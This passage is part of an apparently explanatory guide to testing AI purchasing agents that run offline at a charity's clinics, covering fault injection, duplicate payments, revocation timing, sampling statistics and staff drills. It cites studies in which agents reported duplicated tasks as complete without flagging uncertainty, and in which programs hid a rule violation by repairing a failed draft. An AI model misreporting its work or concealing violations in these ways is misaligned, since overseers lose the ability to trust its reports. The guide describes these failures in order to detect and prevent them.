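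Reviewers should begin with possible harm to people, then actions outside a scope, since each of those may mean a gate is broken. Unknown payments can usually wait a day if the money stays reserved.

### Sampling and hurried approval

The 7,000 valid actions need some checking too. When Li's agents had duplicated an action, they still reported the task as complete in 90% of cases. If a server relied on such reports, it would put duplicates in the valid class, and no reviewer would ever see them. Head office should choose a random sample after it has received the logs, so that no agent can predict which entries a person will check. If a share e of the actions are wrong:

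chance that a sample of n contains at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If 1% of actions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error and takes two and a half hours to check. If the reviewer finds none, the error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean dozens of errors among 7,000 actions. Because a random sample is a poor way to find rare but disastrous errors, the operator should also check every action above a certain value and have software compare the whole log with the card issuer's list.

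A long queue also tempts reviewers to hurry. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 items need a remedy. Reviewers who spend 30 seconds per item might catch 90% of these and miss 15. Working twice as fast would save 12.5 hours, but if they then caught only 60%, they would miss 60. These figures are invented, but an operator can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by adding items with known errors to the queue.

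Approving suggestions in batches is another risk. When Waghmare and Sufi checked their ratings of tools, one of the two acted as reviewer and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches that an AI system had proposed. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong, because it rated a browser search tool as having no effects although the tool could save its results to a file. This is one case with one reviewer, but he had helped to write the rating system and was not working against a deadline. A reviewer at the charity would have less expertise and be under more pressure.

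The review screen can make careless approval harder. It should first show where the agent's actions differ from what current records would allow, because a fluent explanation from the agent could persuade the reviewer before she has seen the facts. It should not offer a button that accepts everything. If the queue is too long to review properly, the operator should leave low-risk items unsettled until the next day and keep the money for them reserved.

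### Whether to narrow a blameless agent's scope

Clinic A's agent did nothing wrong when it bought the painkillers, because news of the revocation could not reach its device. Narrowing the agent's scope as punishment would not deter it, and the clinic would wait longer for supplies during the next storm.

But a scope is meant to limit expected losses, not reward good conduct, so the charity should narrow it if the purchase shows that the original estimates were wrong. The charity chose a 48-hour lease because it expected an important change to the supplier list about once every 960 hours. At that rate, roughly one 36-hour outage in 27 will include such a change, so a single case is not surprising. If the list turns out to change every 480 hours, the same calculation gives a lease of about 24 hours.

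The estimate of harm may need more correction than the estimate of frequency. The 48-hour limit was based on the assumption that buying under a revoked permission does 95 euros of harm an hour. Suppose counterfeit medicines raise this to 495 euros, while an hour of purchasing is still worth 5 euros. The agent should then stop once the chance of a revocation reaches 5 ÷ 500, or 1%, which happens after about ten hours. The charity could adopt a ten-hour limit for medicines and keep 48 hours for gloves and soap.

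Any such change should apply to all three clinics. Clinic A happened to be the one offline when head office removed supplier X, and the other clinics' agents would have made the same purchase. If the charity narrowed only clinic A's scope, it would be treating bad luck as a fault in that clinic's agent.

Good luck can hide a fault in the same way. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested programs that resumed work after a failure. Some broke the rules by restarting from a draft that had failed a required check. They then repaired the draft, so the finished document was correct and showed no sign of the violation. The courier's 30 euros may have been well spent, but clinic A's purchasing permission should stay suspended until the gate can block the same payment.

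## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

Clinic A's gate paid a courier outside the scope, and head office learned of the fault only after a real outage. The charity could have looked for such faults earlier by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. Testers can choose when a failure happens and repeat it. They can unplug a cable or use a network emulator. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between AI agents, mentions emulators such as NetEm, which can lose, delay, duplicate or corrupt real traffic.

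The charity should run its tests on a spare device, with an empty refrigerator, a test account at the card issuer and a stand-in for the supplier.

### Where to cut the connection

Testers need to cut both the link to head office and the connection between the gate and whatever it controls, such as the card reader. For a glove purchase from supplier X, the programme has 16 basic tests. The table gives the result that counts as a pass:

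| Connection fails | Nothing else changes | Head office revokes supplier X | A premise changes | Someone restores an old backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | The agent buys once, within its scope | It may buy until the revocation arrives, and head office then flags the purchase | The gate refuses if the change is visible on site, such as a price above the limit; otherwise head office flags the purchase later | The gate detects the old counter and stops purchases, while the refrigerator keeps running |
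| During the payment | The money stays reserved and nobody pays again | The agent may look up the payment but not repeat it | Nobody repeats the payment under the old approval | The reservation survives |
| After the payment, before the receipt | A later lookup finds one payment | The lookup still works, and new purchases stop | The payment stands, and head office flags it | The restored agent does not pay again |
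| During reconciliation | Work resumes where it stopped, and no order goes out twice | Revocations that have arrived stay in force | The server checks each queued order again at release | A restored head-office server does not put supplier X back on the approved list |

The last test covers head office's backups. If head office restores its server from yesterday's backup, the server could send the clinics a supplier list that undoes today's revocation.

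The gap between a payment and its receipt may last only milliseconds, so a tester who unplugs a cable will rarely do so within it. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) instead stopped an agent's software at set points, such as after a test service made a change but before the agent's ledger recorded it. Testers also need proof that each fault occurred. Xu could not confirm this for 500 of the original trials on each of two computers, and had to run new trials that recorded every fault.

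Some test cases should look identical to the agent but require different responses. In LIMBO, the test system that Li built for his study of duplicated actions, a timeout could mean that the service had carried out the request or that it never had, so an agent that always retries or never retries will fail one of the two cases.

Revocation tests need a comparison too. Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026), which describes a platform for running agents on cloud servers and local devices, reports a test with six pairs of runs. In each run, the developers interrupted the software on a computer while a permitted file read was waiting. They then withdrew the agent's permissions in one run of each pair. After the restart, the six agents that had kept their permissions finished the task, while the other six completed the waiting read but wrote nothing. Without the runs that kept permissions, a system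 that could not write anything after an interruption would also have passed.

The charity cannot rely on documentation in place of the backup tests. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five agent toolkits continue after an interruption, and no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed actions although its documentation said it would not. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash but not after a pause for human input. The charity should therefore repeat these tests whenever it upgrades its toolkit.

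### Scoring against the receiving system's records

An agent can finish its task correctly and still have done part of it twice. In another Nexus experiment, a task had six steps, each of which added a row to an outside service's database. The testers stopped the agent's program after the service had saved step three but before the agent had recorded it. They tried four ways of recovering, six times each:

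| Recovery method | Correct final outputs | Repeated steps in the service's database |
|---|---|---|
| No record of completed steps | 6 of 6 | 18 |
| A record, and a pause until someone orders a retry | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| A record and an automatic retry, but the service ignores reference numbers | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| A record and an automatic retry, and the service recognises reference numbers | 6 of 6 | 0 |

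A tester who checked only the final outputs would have rated all four methods equally. In the second row, the pause worked, because nothing more happened until someone ordered a retry, and it was the retry that caused the duplicate. A nurse who presses "try again" without checking whether the first payment went through could also cause a duplicate.

A task's status can be as misleading as its output. When the Nexus testers cancelled 12 tasks whose programs never checked for cancellation, the system marked all 12 as cancelled, but every program ran to the end. Programs stopped at once if they checked before every step. When the charity tests clinic A's stop switch, it should therefore check the card statement rather than rely on the word "stopped" on a screen. Nexilume was testing its own product in small, scripted experiments, so the results show that these errors can happen but not how often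 they do.

Li's study is much larger. LIMBO simulates six services, including billing and email, and attaches each fault to one chosen request, so every model faces the same failure. A program grades each run from a ledger of what the services did, similar to Marla and Bhatnagar's hidden ledger for refunds. In 80% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete and listed no action as uncertain, so someone reading the report would have had no reason to check.

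Li also measured how much the model, the surrounding software and the tools' own rules each affected duplicates:

| Share of the explained variation in duplicates | A lookup can show what happened | A lookup cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tools' rules, such as whether they accept reference numbers | 30% | 81% |

The remaining share came from the type of fault. In a separate comparison, the surrounding software explained at most 3%. Three production agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal program. When every service accepted reference numbers, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 35–37% to zero in all four programs. The charity therefore needs new tests when it adds a supplier with a different payment system, even if the agent hasn't changed.

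Some network software automatically resends a request that times out. In LIMBO, this setting cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated requests before the model received any error.

Clinic A's test would be scored against the card issuer's test statement, the stand-in supplier's order list, a separate thermometer and a count of the boxes. The agent's log is still useful for explaining a failure. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A failure of this kind needs a check that uses the evidence, because more logging would not have helped.

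### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong:

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects | Actions that took effect although the scope, or a revocation that had reached the device, forbade them | Forbidden attempts |
| Duplicates | Actions that took effect more often than intended, including any that someone later refunded | Permitted actions with a fault |
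| Needless refusals | Actions the gate blocked although the scope allowed them | Permitted attempts |
| Unresolved outcomes | Actions still without a settled result at a fixed time after the link returns, such as 24 hours | All actions in the outage |
| Time to full reconciliation | Hours from the link's return until the last action is settled | One figure for each outage |

Testers should count purchases separately if the agent made them after a revocation but before the device could have received it, since they reflect the length of the lease and not a fault in the gate.

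The charity has to read these measures together. A gate that refuses every action produces no unauthorised effects or duplicates, but the number of refusals shows the problem. A low duplicate count can also hide unresolved outcomes. When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system to find out what happened, the agent software still produced no duplicates, but all 100 actions interrupted after taking effect stayed uncertain, compared with none when the step was on.

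The safeguards in Xu's tests also had drawbacks. The full set would not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so when the testers made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The safeguards also cut speed to about a seventh, but the slower computer still handled three actions a second, far more than clinic A needs.

Time to full reconciliation should include the slowest case. Recovery in Xu's dedicated tests typically took about a second or less, but that figure covers only successful recoveries, none of which involved human decisions. At clinic A, 19 of the 20 actions might be settled within an hour while the fan payment stays uncertain until the eighth day. Full reconciliation then takes eight days, but an average over the 19 settled actions would leave out that delay.

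### How little a clean record proves

The formula for sampling an agent's log also applies to tests. If n independent trials all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. If each of clinic A's 20 actions in an outage had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%.

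Smaller tests provide even weaker evidence. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in 100 trials each. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without an abort, and one skill with no aborts in testing did abort in later use.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Xu's 7,513 trials on each computer reused only 24 cases, and repeating one case 300 times reveals little about others. Li corrects for this with a standard formula:

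effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of trials per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the charity runs 12 scenarios 25 times each and ρ is 0.2, its 300 trials count as about 52, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 6%. If ρ is 1, they count as 12, and the bound is 22%. When no trial fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results, because they are all the same, and has to assume a value.

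A claim of "0% failures" means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that such a figure might not even mean zero failures, since someone may have rounded it down.

Attackers can also keep trying after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps and a record of ten failed attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports a claim that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same claim for only ten attempts. Clinic A's gate should therefore cancel any partial approvals after a refused payment, so that an attacker has to start again.

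Fault injection makes each trial more informative. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares a test that exposes 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of acceptable ones with ordinary trials in which an unsafe system fails once in 1,000. She calculates that passing the first test once provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary trials without a failure.

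Suppose one payment in 50 loses its receipt. If the charity forces this fault in 300 independent trials and sees no duplicate, then at most 1% of lost receipts lead to a duplicate, or one payment in 5,000 overall. Showing the same thing with ordinary payments would take about 15,000 of them without a duplicate. The calculation covers only this fault, and it depends on the estimate of one in 50 being right. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on problems reported publicly on GitHub. Because such reports are a biased sample, it describes its test as a stress test and not a certification.

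The gate's rules are ordinary code, which gives the same answer to the same input, so testing one purchase just below each limit and one just above it is more useful than testing 300 purchases of gloves. Repeated trials are for the model, the network and the timing of crashes, because these vary.

### Testing the smaller local model

Results from the large remote model don't carry over to the model on clinic A's device. In LIMBO, two weaker models duplicated an action in 18% of cases after a lost confirmation, compared with 0.5% for the six leading models. After a misleading server error, the rates were 47% and 8%. Even the weaker models ran in data centres, so a model small enough to run on the clinic's device might do worse.

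Weaker models also depended more on the wording of their instructions. When Li removed one sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, the weaker models' duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% on faults that a lookup could settle, and the leading models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The charity should therefore test the exact model the clinic will use, compressed to the same precision and given the same instructions.

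Testing should also cover the model and the gate together. Li added software that attached reference numbers where services accepted them and checked for an earlier success before allowing a retry. The weakest of four models then completed 76% of tasks exactly once, up from 59%, matching the other three. But GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on requests that arrived late rose from 50% to 71%, because the software notified it that a check would precede any retry and it then asked a person less often.

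The device should run for the full 48 hours with its network hardware off, because a test in the office might silently use the remote model. Testers should also cut the link halfway through a task to see whether the smaller model resumes at the right step. They should then give the smaller model the same forged supplier notice that the larger model has already seen.

### Whole-fleet outages and staff drills

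The charity should shut down its test server so that all three agents lose contact together, let each spend up to its limit, and reconnect them in the same second. Their combined spending must stay within 6,000 euros. Testing one clinic at a time would miss the kind of backlog that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. A larger operator can simulate hundreds of devices and give its reviewers the resulting queue.

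Processes that recover at the same time can also each act on the same approval. When Khan had several processes resume one saved approval at once, every process carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test set-ups. The same thing happened in all ten attempts across two separate computers. If head office restarted two copies of its server after a crash, both might send the dressings order. Khan's remedy is to have a shared store mark the approval as used before anything runs, so that only one process can proceed.

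Hospitals have long had to work without their computers, though not with AI agents. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, describe an eight-hour failure in a London intensive care unit. The unit had one backup for a failed server and another for a failed network. Staff took longer to work out which had failed because the network loss was patchy and there was no hospital-wide plan. A clinic drill should likewise have the nurse work out whether the mast or head office's server is down, since that determines whom she can still reach.

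Drills can also show how long the fallback takes. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that during a planned 90-minute shutdown at night, staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system, and each took nearly 19 minutes on average. The staff had advance notice, so prescriptions would probably take longer in a surprise daytime failure. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes an exercise at Yongin Severance Hospital that took seven simulated patients from registration to payment with the records system down.

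The charity could follow two or three invented patients through an outage in the same way. A test scope that expires after one hour would let staff practise taking over purchases without waiting two days. They should also practise using the stop switch, finding the printed instructions and starting the emergency procedure without calling head office. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, suggests drills twice a year. The study covered mass-casualty disasters and did not compare drill frequencies, so the charity should treat twice a year as a starting point and add a drill whenever key staff change.

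### A checklist for an auditor

Someone who did not build the arrangement should go through this list. If the charity cannot produce the evidence for a row, it should switch off the related permissions until it can.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does every job have a fallback for a lost link and another for an expired scope? | A test that ran past the expiry time |
| Who decided what the agent may do alone? | A signed list with the cost of waiting, the worst foreseeable loss and the barred actions |
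| Does the gate enforce every limit? | Refused purchases just above each limit, and no matching payments on the card statement |
| Can anyone gain a permission by cutting the link? | The same requests, tried online and offline |
| Can the clinics overspend together? | A test with all of them offline, including renewed scopes |
| Do old backups or slow clocks restore money or time? | Tests on the clinic's device and on head office's server |
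| Do revocations take effect before queued orders go out? | A test with a revoked supplier's order in the queue |
| Did the testers cut the connection at all four points? | Results for all 16 tests, with proof that each fault occurred |
| Whose records decided the score? | Statements from the card issuer and supplier, which the agent cannot edit |
| How many trials are behind each "zero failures"? | The numbers of trials and separate scenarios, and the resulting upper bound |
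| Did the tests use what is running now? | Matching versions of the model, instructions, gate and toolkit |
| Which outcomes are still unknown? | A list with the age of each, the money reserved and the person responsible |
| Can staff manage without the agent? | The date of the last drill, the times measured and the faults corrected since |
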